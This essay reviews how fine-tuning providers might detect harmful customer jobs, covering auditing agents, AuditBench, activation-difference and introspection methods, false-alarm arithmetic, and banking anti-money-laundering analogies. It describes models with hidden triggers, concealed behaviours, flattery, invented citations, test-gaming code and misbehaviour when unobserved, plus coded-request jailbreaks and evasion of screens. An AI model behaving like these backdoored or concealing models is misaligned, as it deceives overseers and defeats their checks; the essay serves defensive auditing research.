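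6. run Python code, mainly to encode and decode messages.

The agent could use the tools in any order and any number of times, then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 to 2 meant consistently appropriate answers, and 9 or 10 meant severe and systematic failures. The provider chooses a threshold and treats any job that scores at or above it as harmful.

For each set of tools, the researchers ran 20 independent audits of every model, 160 of harmful models and 100 of benign ones. The table gives the detection rate at three false positive rates:

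| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Viewing the data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions, HEx-PHI | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions, adapted HEx-PHI | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
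| Data, questions, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, questions, adapted HEx-PHI, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Questioning the models without seeing the training data was little better than guessing, because the agent didn't know what to ask. Being able to view the data helped more than any other single tool. When the agent could also adapt HEx-PHI to what it had read, it detected 45.3% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 1.9% when it had to use the standard version.

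Giving the agent more tools did not always improve detection. Its AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.788 when it could question the models as well as view the data. Adding the summary to the tool set that included the adapted HEx-PHI lowered detection at a 1% false positive rate from 47.7% to 4.2%, although detection at a 5% rate rose slightly.

These swings are so large partly because the agent's scores are coarse. With all the tools, a threshold of 9 gives a 1% false positive rate, because one of the 100 benign audits scored 9 or more. Raising the threshold to 10 removes that false alarm but cuts detection from 56.2% to 6.2%, because half of the harmful audits scored exactly 9. At such strict limits, one or two audits can change the ranking of the tool sets by chance.

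AUROC is steadier because it uses all the scores. The full set of tools had an AUROC of 0.811, lower than that of viewing the data alone. The benign audits cover only five different files, so a provider that adopted the threshold of 9 could see a quite different false positive rate among its own customers.

### Hard cases and false alarms

With all its tools and a threshold of 9, the agent caught each of the eight harmful models in at least some of that model's 20 audits. The model trained on number lists was the hardest to catch. When the agent flagged it, it was often because the prompts told the model to give only numbers. The agent suspected that this wording was a disguised way to get around the model's refusals, tried it on harmful requests and got harmful answers. In these cases the verdict was right, but the agent had not discovered that the lists themselves carried the misalignment.

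The agent learned the simpler of the two codes from a few rows of the file and used it to write a harmful request. The fine-tuned model gave a harmful reply, while the original model failed to interpret the request. The agent more often missed the other code, which requires the reader to keep track of word order over a longer text. In the ordinary file, the agent found the few harmful rows once it could get a summary of the whole file.

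The model with a trigger received some of the highest scores. Egler and her co-authors suspect that Claude Sonnet 4's training data included descriptions of such models. All eight kinds of harmful job came from published research, so the agent might do worse on a new kind.

Some of the false alarms were understandable. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent or useful. The agent gave high scores to the protein data, which it mistook for false medical information. The insecure code meant for teaching could help an attacker.

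A more basic problem is that a skilled agent can get harmful answers out of a benign model too. A harmful answer is therefore evidence against the customer's data only if the original model refuses the same request put in the same way.

### Combining ten audits

Results vary a lot between single audits, partly because the agent may fixate on whichever rows it reads. The researchers therefore tried running ten audits and giving the reports to an eleventh agent. This agent could read the full transcripts and investigate further, and only its score counted. All the agents could view the data and question both models, but had no other tools.

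| | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Ten audits and a final agent | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 0.843 |

The improvement is greatest at very low false positive rates, where a provider most needs it. But it is smaller than it would be if the audits were independent. If one audit has a 20% chance of catching a harmful job, at least one of ten independent audits should catch it 89% of the time. Flagging a job whenever any audit raises an alarm would also turn a 1% false positive rate into nearly 10%, so the final agent has to weigh the reports. Even allowing for that, detection of only about 50% suggests that the agent misses some harmful jobs in almost every audit.

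False alarms can be just as persistent. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a language model that reviews a one-page summary of how training changed another model's weights. The reviewing model wrongly flagged seven ordinary clean updates, and flagged five of them again when the researchers changed its instructions. Repeating a review removes errors caused by chance, but not errors caused by something odd about a harmless job.

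One audit with these two tools took about 24 steps over several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Ten audits and a final one would cost at least $11, or about 9% of the average job's price. That is affordable for large jobs, but not for a job with 50 examples for which the customer pays very little.

A better auditing model might improve the results more cheaply. With the same two tools and a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of the harmful jobs and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%, and much stronger models have appeared since. The researchers could not use Claude Opus 4, a stronger model at the time, because its safeguards made it refuse to discuss certain weapons or coded text. A provider that audits with its own model could presumably relax such safeguards for audits.

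### Comparing activations before and after

Egler and her co-authors also expected the agent to improve if it could look inside the models, as a provider can.

The simplest approach is to run both models on the same text and subtract their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the training data. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they calculated

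**d**ⱼ = average of [**h**ⱼ(fine-tuned) − **h**ⱼ(original)]

where **h**ⱼ stands for the activations in the middle layer of the model. They then read the result in two ways. One translates **d**ⱼ into the words it most resembles. The other adds a multiple of **d**ⱼ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday questions, which exaggerates whatever the training taught it.

Both methods worked on a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, as in the owl experiment. The words for its activation difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers exaggerated the difference and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its reply included a "cozy cat coffee".

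Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had been trained for. When the agent could also send five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model, it identified the broad aim for 91% of the models. With the results but no prompts, it identified the aim for 82%. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

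This is impressive, but the models were easy to analyze because each had learned one narrow thing from very uniform data. The traces faded when the training data also included unrelated text, and broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left almost none. Many customers' files fall between these extremes. The method also reveals a job's subject whether or not the job is harmful, so a model tuned to give baking tips would show traces of baking.

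*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token, again on unrelated text. Even when both models would write the same token, fine-tuning may have made others slightly more likely. The tokens whose probabilities rise most often are an indication of what the fine-tuned model learned. This method requires the full list of probabilities but no activations. When a model had learned two subjects, the method could separate them.

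Activations can also be described in sentences. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used two networks. One describes activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. The networks were trained only on the original models, but they still worked on lightly fine-tuned versions. For most of the models that had learned to conceal a secret word, the description of the activation difference revealed the word. On emergent misalignment, the method did better than a test that used only the models' answers, but worse than the best methods for comparing models.

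Whether such methods avoid false alarms depends on what counts as harmless. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares two models feature by feature, and found nothing suspicious when the two were identical copies. This is only a minimum requirement, because honest customers' fine-tuning jobs also change the model. *CANARY* (2026) uses a somewhat harder test. Its detector, which looks for signs of harmful training in a model's activations, gave no signal for a model trained on a harmless legal persona. In the same study, a test of the models' answers to 30 prompts found nothing until harmful medical advice made up 7.5% of the training data.

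*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a larger test of false alarms, with 48 clean models, each trained on examples of a different task. The method wrongly flagged one model in the first run, two in the second and one in the third. It flagged the same model in all three runs because the word "record" appeared in nearly all of that model's answers and in none of the original model's. The model had learned this from its task, as anyone who had seen the training data would have known.

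### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these tools on the same models. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that describe it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit its behaviour when asked. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, type of data and concealment method.

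An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, without seeing the training data. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only use ordinary chat. With the three best tools, it succeeded 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% of the time. Each of these tools uses a second language model to write many varied prompts that question the target in an unusual way, such as having it continue a piece of raw text. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. For example, the agent never used the raw-text tool in two-thirds of the audits where that tool was available.

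One of these tools can recover a trigger without the training data. It has the target write the user's next message instead of its own. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Asked to write as a user, it invented people who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treated such users. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another, but it rarely did so with chat alone.

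Tools that look inside the model did less well. On the easiest group of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but they lowered it on models with the stronger concealment training. The agent often could not turn a clue into the right guess. In one model, for example, the tool found features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. It missed the hidden behaviour, which was to write programs that just print the answers the tests expect.

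Other tools distracted the agent. One made the target more likely to confess, but the target often confessed to things it had not done. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. A similar problem may explain why the agent that investigated fine-tuning jobs sometimes did worse with extra tools.

Customers mostly upload prompts and responses, so the models trained on conversations are the most relevant to a fine-tuning provider. These models were harder to audit, and with the stronger concealment training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. But a provider can read the training data, and few customers will have trained their model to conceal what it learned. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so AuditBench can't show how often a tool would lead the agent to accuse an innocent customer.

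### Models that describe what they have learned

Instead of interpreting a model from outside, a provider could try to get the model to report what training has taught it. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of one model, each of which had learned to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, after a three-digit code. They then used 4,660 of them to train an adapter, a LoRA correction that they could attach to any of the versions. Training minimised

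L(*A*) = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log p(*y*ᵢ | *q*; *M*ᵢ + *A*)

where *M*ᵢ is one of the *n* practice models, *A* is the adapter, *q* is the question "What topic were you trained on?" and *y*ᵢ is the correct answer. The loss is small when the same adapter makes every practice model name its own topic.

They tested the adapter on the 100 remaining versions, without giving the codes. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers from the small model Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter worked almost as well on a kind of trigger that was not used in training.

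However, an adapter that the researchers trained to report the codes got none of the 100 right. Goel and colleagues suggest that working backwards from a behaviour to its trigger may be inherently harder than finding the behaviour. This matters less for a provider, which can look for the trigger in the customer's file.

More seriously, the adapter for topics was almost useless on models that had learned a news story, scoring 1.25. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more varied training. They trained their main adapter on about 600 models in six categories, including models with triggers, models with rare quirks and models that play harmful roles. In a second stage, they trained it to prefer accurate reports to plausible but invented ones.

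On AuditBench, an agent with this adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but they appear to leave out the raw-text tool, for which Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be only about one point. The adapter did clearly better than the other tools that look inside the model, the best of which reached 44%.

The test closest to a provider's problem used nine models that behave normally in plain language but comply with harmful requests in a code. The researchers asked each model a fixed set of questions with the adapter attached, and another model condensed the answers into five guesses about its behaviour. The guesses included the right behaviour 57.8% of the time, and in at least one of five runs for seven of the nine models. The answers described compliance with harmful requests but never mentioned the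 code. The models used to train the adapter included nothing resembling coded messages.

These results don't show that the adapter is better than the auditing agent, which scored 56.2%, because the adapter had five guesses and all nine models were harmful. Shenoy and colleagues write that the adapter has a high false positive rate, as it tends to report the behaviours it was trained on even in models that lack them. Including more harmless models in the training set might help, but in a related experiment, adding models that play harmless roles cut correct reports of misaligned traits on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the adapter learned to predict harmless behaviour.

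Even a correct report may be incomplete. One model had learned 52 habits that served the single hidden aim of scoring well with the system that grades its answers. With the adapter, the model's reports covered 16 of the habits, compared with 2 without it, but they never mentioned the aim.

### Training the model a little further

A model that already has a hidden tendency should need less training to show it openly. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use this as a test. They train the suspect model briefly on blatant examples of a behaviour but let only a small, random fraction *p* of the trainable weights change. They then calculate

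*R* = (strength of the behaviour after training the fraction *p*) / (strength after training all the weights)

If *R* is close to 1, a little training was enough, which suggests that the tendency was already there. The choice of *p* matters because no model learns anything with too few weights, and every model learns the behaviour with too many.

For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it cannot run. It never did this on the researchers' ordinary test prompts, and only a large automated search for prompts had found the behaviour. With 5% of the weights, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour. *R* was 0.00 for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found in the model.

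The test works without the trigger that sets off the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting techniques could not distinguish these models from harmless controls, but further training could. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their original model, even though the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviours. The test was weaker on one model that had learned to leave tasks unfinished, which did not learn that behaviour noticeably more easily than the other models did.

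A provider has an ideal control for this test: the model before fine-tuning on the customer's data. But the provider has to name the behaviour in advance and write examples of it. Kane and colleagues also have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

How practical these methods are also depends on how much of the work a provider can do once and reuse:

| Method | Once for each original model | For each job |
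|---|---|---|
| Auditing agent | Nothing | Read the file and question both models |
| Activation differences | Record activations on a set of texts | Record them again for the fine-tuned model |
| Introspection adapter | Train hundreds of practice models and the adapter | Attach the adapter and ask questions |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Write examples of each behaviour and train the original on them | Run several short rounds of training |

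An introspection adapter takes a lot of compute to train but little to run, so it suits a provider with many jobs on a few models. Further training takes more compute for each job and each behaviour tested, so it makes sense mainly for jobs that already look suspicious. Chen and colleagues see their forecasts from the training data as a complement to audits of the finished model, and a provider could use them to decide which jobs should get the slower tests.

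## False alarms when harmful jobs are rare

Suppose a provider runs the auditing agent on every fine-tuning job and treats a risk score of 9 or 10 as an alarm. With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of harmful jobs at that threshold and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. Even with this low error rate, most alarms will be false if harmful jobs are rare enough, because the harmless jobs flagged will outnumber the harmful jobs detected.

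Precision is the share of flagged jobs that are in fact harmful. Bayes' rule gives it as

precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

where π is the base rate (the share of all jobs that are harmful), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate. If 100 of 100,000 jobs are harmful, the agent catches about 56 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless jobs, which is 999. The precision is therefore 56 / 1,055, or about 5%. The result changes a great deal with the base rate:

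| Base rate | Harmful jobs caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 562 | 990 | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 56 | 999 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |

An alarm is still a good reason to investigate a job. In the middle row, a flagged job is about 53 times as likely to be harmful as a job picked at random. But a provider that blocked every flagged job would stop about 18 harmless jobs for each harmful one.

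A second review can raise precision considerably. If it confirmed 90% of the true alarms and only 5% of the false ones, the middle row would be left with about 51 true alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of about 50%. The provider would still catch half of all harmful jobs, and reviewers would look at only 1,055 of the 100,000 jobs. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, though, the same review would leave 5 true alarms and 50 false ones.

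These figures are invented, and a real review would do this well only if it made different mistakes from the first one.

Nobody outside the providers knows the real base rate, and the providers may not know it either. They can't work it out from the number of alarms, because the agent would flag 1.06% of all jobs at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and 1.01% at 1 in 10,000. To tell these apart, a provider would have to know the false positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. It could instead investigate a random sample of jobs very thoroughly. If it found no harmful jobs among 3,000, it could be 95% confident that the base rate was below 1 in 1,000.

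The base rate also depends on what counts as harmful. Very few customers may be saboteurs, but many more may accidentally weaken a model's refusals with ordinary data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* counts such jobs as benign, so a provider that cares about effects rather than intent would count some of the auditing agent's false alarms as correct detections.

### Uncertainty in the 1% figure

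The false positive rate of 1% comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs. Even if those audits were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If 100 of 100,000 jobs were harmful, that interval would mean about 30 to 5,400 false alarms, and precision from 65% down to 1%.

The 100 audits were not independent, because the agent audited each of five benign models 20 times. For predicting how the agent will treat the next customer's file, the sample size is closer to five than to 100. If the agent always flagged a kind of file that a quarter of honest customers had, five honest customers' files picked at random would include none of that kind 24% of the time.

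However, the researchers deliberately included hard cases among their files, such as texts in Kashmiri and insecure code for teaching. Most customers want something more routine, like sorting support tickets, so the real false positive rate might be lower than in the study.

The detection rate of 56.2% at a 1% false positive rate is probably too optimistic. It was the best result from nine sets of tools tried on the same 13 models, and the best of nine results is usually partly luck. The researchers also used the same audits to set the threshold of 9. A fairer test would fix the tools and the threshold first, then try them on new models.

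One set of tools detected 45.3% of the harmful jobs and flagged none of the 100 benign audits, but if those audits were independent, that result is consistent with a true false positive rate as high as 3.6%. If the tools did raise no false alarms on real customers' jobs, that would be far better than detecting 56.2% of harmful jobs with a 1% false positive rate.

Providers could measure the false alarm rate much better than outside researchers because they have many real jobs to test. If audits of 1,000 different harmless jobs produced 10 false alarms, the confidence interval for that rate would narrow to between 0.5% and 1.8%.

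Providers may need a much lower false alarm rate than that. If 1 in 1,000 jobs is harmful and an agent detects 56.2% of those, it can flag only about one in 1,800 harmless jobs if half of its alarms are to be right. To show with 95% confidence that the agent meets this limit, a provider would need to run it on about 5,300 harmless jobs without a single false alarm. The audits would be cheap, at about $1 each for the simpler version of the agent, but staff would have to check any alarms by hand because a few of the jobs might actually be harmful.

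### How many of banks' alerts are useful

Banks have long worked with low precision. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* covers 19 large American banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. That is one report for every 25 alerts. The share of alerts that contributed to a report must be somewhat higher than 4%, because investigators often combine several alerts into one case.

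Some of the banks also recorded whether law enforcement followed up on their reports, and the median follow-up rate was 4%. If 4% of alerts led to reports and 4% of reports led to inquiries at every bank, 10,000 alerts would produce 400 reports and 16 inquiries. At banks that recorded the type of activity, 18% of alerts were about structuring, and 3,545 reports on structuring led to inquiries.

The institute represents banks and considers the present rules outdated, so it has an interest in showing that they produce little. Inquiries are also a narrow measure of a report's usefulness, because investigators can read it in the government's database without contacting the bank.

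If only 4% of a bank's alerts are correct, 96% of the customers it flags are harmless. Its false positive rate is a different figure, the share of harmless customers that it flags, and can be much lower. Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom 1,000 launder money, and its software flags 10,000 customers, including 400 of the launderers. The other 9,600 alerts, or 96%, are false. But the bank has flagged only 9,600 of its 999,000 harmless customers, so its false positive rate is just under 1%.

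By these measures, the invented bank does about as well as the auditing agent would at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Comparing the bank's 96% with the agent's 1% would wrongly suggest that the agent was far better. The Bank Policy Institute's figures are not enough to calculate the real banks' false positive rate, because they don't include the number of customers or transactions that caused no alert. They also show only how many alerts did not lead to a report, not how many were false.

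More recent figures suggest that reports start few investigations but help with many. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Among the investigations that the US tax authority's criminal division opened in fiscal year 2025, 11.7% began with a report that a bank or other business filed under anti-money-laundering rules, but in 88.6% the main subject appeared in at least one such report. At the FBI, 47.6% of active investigations in the organised drug crime programme and 15.1% of those into international terrorism had links to suspicious activity or cash reports.

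In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthony (2026) argues that the system has failed. He compares an estimated 275 tax investigations with the 28.7 million reports of all kinds that businesses filed in the year. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of those reports are routine records of large cash transactions, not accusations, and the investigations are from a single agency. The 275 also seems to include only investigations that began with a suspicious activity report. Anthony's method gives about 308 when all kinds of report are included. His broader point is stronger. If reports mostly help once investigators already suspect someone, the investigators could perhaps get a warrant for the same records.

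In Britain, the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* list 866,616 suspicious activity reports for the year to March 2025. In 57,666 of these, a bank or other firm asked for consent to go ahead with a transaction that might involve criminal property. According to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*, these requests led to 2,048 measures against assets, such as freezing an account, or about one measure for every 28 requests.

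However, a small share of reports can be very valuable. The UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 Outcomes Progress Report* estimates that suspicious activity reports helped the authorities deny criminals £230.4 million of assets in the financial year ending 2023, or 36% of the total value denied.

Low precision also does less damage when an alert leads only to a report. A bank that files a mistaken report can leave the customer's account open, and the customer may never notice. Blocking an honest customer's fine-tuning job harms them immediately. The British consent requests are a closer comparison to blocking a job, since the firm is asking whether to carry out the transaction.

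### Why banks report too much

Banks have reasons to report customers they don't seriously suspect. The economist Előd Takáts models this in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), in which a bank observes its customers and a government investigates the bank's reports. The government fines the bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one.

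A simplified version of the bank's decision is to file a report whenever

*q* × *F* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the customer is laundering money, *F* is the cost to the bank of missing a launderer and *c* is the cost of a report. A Bank Policy Institute survey found that a report takes 21.41 hours on average, ten times FinCEN's estimate (Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* describes the dispute). At an assumed $50 an hour, that is about $1,070. If missing a launderer costs the bank an average of $1 million, it should report anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of being one. If the government raises the fine to $10 million, the bar falls to 0.01%.

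Without fines, a bank would have little reason to look for laundering. But as the fines grow, the bank reports weaker and weaker cases, and in the extreme it reports everyone. The government then learns nothing from the fact that the bank reported a customer. Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report, which would make banks more selective.

Penalties are large enough to matter. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year on only three businesses. *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, by the American law firm Adams & Reese, describes many reports that were based on cash activity or on unusual but lawful behaviour. Thomson Reuters' *AI-driven SARs* forecasts a sharp rise in the number of reports over the next two to four years, because AI agents will make them cheaper to write. The formula also implies a rise, because if *c* falls by 90%, so does the level of suspicion at which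 a report is worth filing.

The government can also reduce the number of reports by raising the dollar limits. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a FinCEN analysis showing that if both limits had been twice as high in 2018, banks would have filed 65% fewer reports of large cash transactions but only 21% fewer suspicious activity reports. Suspicious activity reports would presumably have fallen less because many suspicious transactions are well above the limit.

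American regulators now want banks to focus on their riskiest customers. In April, FinCEN proposed judging banks more by their results and less by whether they follow procedures (Orrick, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements*, 2026). FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction (Greenberg Traurig, *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*). The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. It would aim its enforcement at "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026).

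These changes would lower the formula's *F* for a single missed launderer, so banks would probably file fewer reports on weak suspicions. They might also try less hard to detect laundering. The overhaul was still a proposal in late October, and *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) describes a debate over whether the overhaul will make supervision smarter or just weaker.

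### Honest customers who lose access

When a customer sets off many alerts, a bank may find it cheapest to close the account, even if it thinks the customer is probably innocent. A small account earns the bank little, so one or two reports, at 21 hours each, are enough to make it unprofitable. According to Anthony, FinCEN's annual review leaves out the harm to people who have lost their accounts this way. It is unclear how many there are.

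The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's study also considered a very large group of customers high-risk, about 2.36 million. At the median bank, about 6% of these customers were the subject of a suspicious activity report, and law enforcement followed up on 0.3%.

Banks must keep their suspicious activity reports (SARs) secret, even from the customers they report. This prevents launderers from learning that they are being watched, but it also prevents innocent customers from correcting a mistake. According to Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*, US regulators recently said that a bank may talk to a reported customer about possible fraud, as long as it doesn't reveal that the report exists.

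Fine-tuning customers at least find out that a job has failed, but some have complained publicly that they can't find out why. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes a file that OpenAI rejected as unsafe for GPT-4.1 mini and several other models but accepted for GPT-3.5. The developer had run every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none of them. Another developer wrote that if the same data can fail a month later, the time and money spent preparing it are wasted.

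In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer reports much the same experience and asks whether OpenAI applies a hidden threshold to the cumulative risk of all the examples. This is consistent with the error message, which gives the reason as either "too many examples" that violate OpenAI's policies or an attempt to create outputs that violate them. So OpenAI seems to check text files before training, though it doesn't explain how.

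*OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes a fine-tuning job on Microsoft's service that failed the check for violence. The error message had a place to list the harmful lines but listed none. Cohen removed the conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, tried again and got the same error. The file included dialogue from films and television, which may explain the result. Cohen's clean-up script also defined a very strict threshold but used the tool's ordinary yes-or-no verdicts instead. Microsoft's own filter may also reject a file that passes OpenAI's tool.

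These stories are anecdotes, since none of the developers published their data. They also can't show that the providers were wrong. If a provider rejects a file as a whole although no single example looks harmful, that could be a false alarm or a correct detection of a harmful file made of harmless examples.

The number of complaints is also weak evidence about the false positive rate. Customers whose jobs go through have no reason to post, and if a service handled 300,000 harmless jobs, even a rate of 0.1% would give 300 customers good reason to complain. The complaints are better evidence that rejections were poorly explained. All three developers had tried to find the bad examples themselves with a tool that judges one text at a time, which could not have worked if the provider had judged the file as a whole.

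### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The study of auditing agents leaves the choice of threshold to each provider's needs. One way to choose is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *M* be the cost of releasing a harmful model, *B* the cost of blocking a harmless job and *p* the chance that a particular job is harmful. Blocking the job is the cheaper choice if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means that

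*p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

If blocking a harmless job costs $1,000 and releasing a harmful model costs $50,000, the provider should block any job with more than about a 2% chance of being harmful. If 1 in 1,000 jobs is harmful, a flagged job has a 5% chance of being harmful, so the provider should block it. If 1 in 10,000 jobs is harmful, the chance is 0.6%, and the provider should let the flagged job through unless it has further evidence of harm.

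The same comparison can show how strict the agent's threshold should be. With all its tools and a threshold of 10, the agent detected 6.2% of harmful jobs and raised no false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 jobs were harmful, lowering the threshold to 9 would catch 50 more harmful jobs and flag 999 harmless ones. That is 20 false alarms for each extra catch, which is worthwhile if *M* is more than 20 times *B*. Accepting a 5% false positive rate would catch about 4 more harmful jobs and flag another 3,996 harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each extra catch. If *M* is 50 times *B*, the provider should lower the threshold to 9 but not accept the 5% false positive rate.

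A provider can also do something between blocking a job and approving it. Suppose it sends the 1,055 flagged jobs to the second review described earlier, at $100 each. With the same costs as before, this gives:

| | Block every flagged job | Review first |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | $0 | $106,000 |
| Harmless jobs blocked | $999,000 | $50,000 |
| Harmful jobs that the review lets through | $0 | $281,000 |
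| Total | $999,000 | $437,000 |

The review is much cheaper here. But it mistakenly clears five or six harmful jobs, so if releasing a harmful model costs more than about $150,000, the provider would do better to block every flagged job.

The damage from blocking an honest job and from missing a harmful one both vary from job to job. An honest customer whose job is blocked can lose much more than the price of training, which averaged $120 in the auditing study. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) describes how the job site Indeed used a tuned model to cut the length of its prompts by 80%. This helped Indeed increase the messages it sent to job seekers from fewer than one million a month to about 20 million. Blocking that fine-tuning job by mistake would have been expensive. A provider could also reasonably set a stricter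 threshold for its most capable closed models than for a small open one, which a rejected customer could train elsewhere.

When a provider blocks an honest customer, it loses revenue and goodwill, but much of the damage from a harmful model falls on other people. Without legal penalties or a serious risk to its reputation, the provider will therefore tend to approve too many jobs. Banks under threat of large fines have the opposite incentive. If a regulator copied those fines for fine-tuning, providers could start rejecting any file they find slightly unusual.

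## How evaders adapt to screening

The auditing agent detected 56.2% of the harmful jobs it was tested on, but the researchers had copied those jobs from earlier studies, and nobody had designed them to get past this agent. A real evader could learn about the screen, change the file and try again, or take the file elsewhere.

A simple formula helps to show what the provider can do about this. Let *V* be what a harmful model is worth to the evader, *C* the cost of preparing and submitting a job, *q* the chance of getting caught and *P* what the evader loses if caught, such as an account. The expected gain from one job is

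gain = (1 − *q*)*V* − *qP* − *C*

Screening deters the evader if this is below zero or below what the evader could gain elsewhere. Evaders lower *q* by learning how the screen works, and the best evidence of how they learn comes from finance.

### Trades just below $1,000

In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, told its members to make cryptocurrency exchanges verify customers who trade at least $1,000 or €1,000. Some countries adopted this threshold, while the United States and Australia made exchanges screen every customer. *How strong are international standards in practice?* (Nershi, 2025) used this difference to test whether customers avoid a threshold they know about.

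Nershi counted two months of trades from 2020 in slices of $10. A smooth curve, fitted to the slices away from the threshold, gave the number of trades to expect in the $100 just below it. The bunching estimate is

*b* = (actual trades in the $100 range − expected trades) / (expected trades in an average $10 slice)

If the curve predicts 1,000 trades in each of the ten slices and the exchange records 12,500 in all, *b* is 2.5.

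On exchanges with a threshold, *b* was mostly between 2 and 3, but about 8 for trades between Bitcoin and yen. Nershi describes this as two to eight times more trades than expected. But the formula divides by the number of trades expected in one slice of the range, not all ten, so the excess over the whole range seems to be about 20 to 80%. Exchanges that screened everybody or nobody had no excess below $1,000.

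After the British Virgin Islands introduced the threshold during the study period, the share of Bitcoin-dollar trades in the last $10 below it rose by 7.6 percentage points compared with unregulated exchanges. That is a large change, since the average slice in this comparison holds only 2% of trades. However, Nershi had only about nine days of data from before the new rule and treats this result as supporting evidence.

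The method can't show which customers were criminals, and some may have wanted privacy. But verification was free and customers had to do it only once, so even a small inconvenience changed people's behaviour. The exchanges were supposed to watch for trades sized to avoid screening, yet the bunching continued throughout the two months.

### Laundering that moves elsewhere

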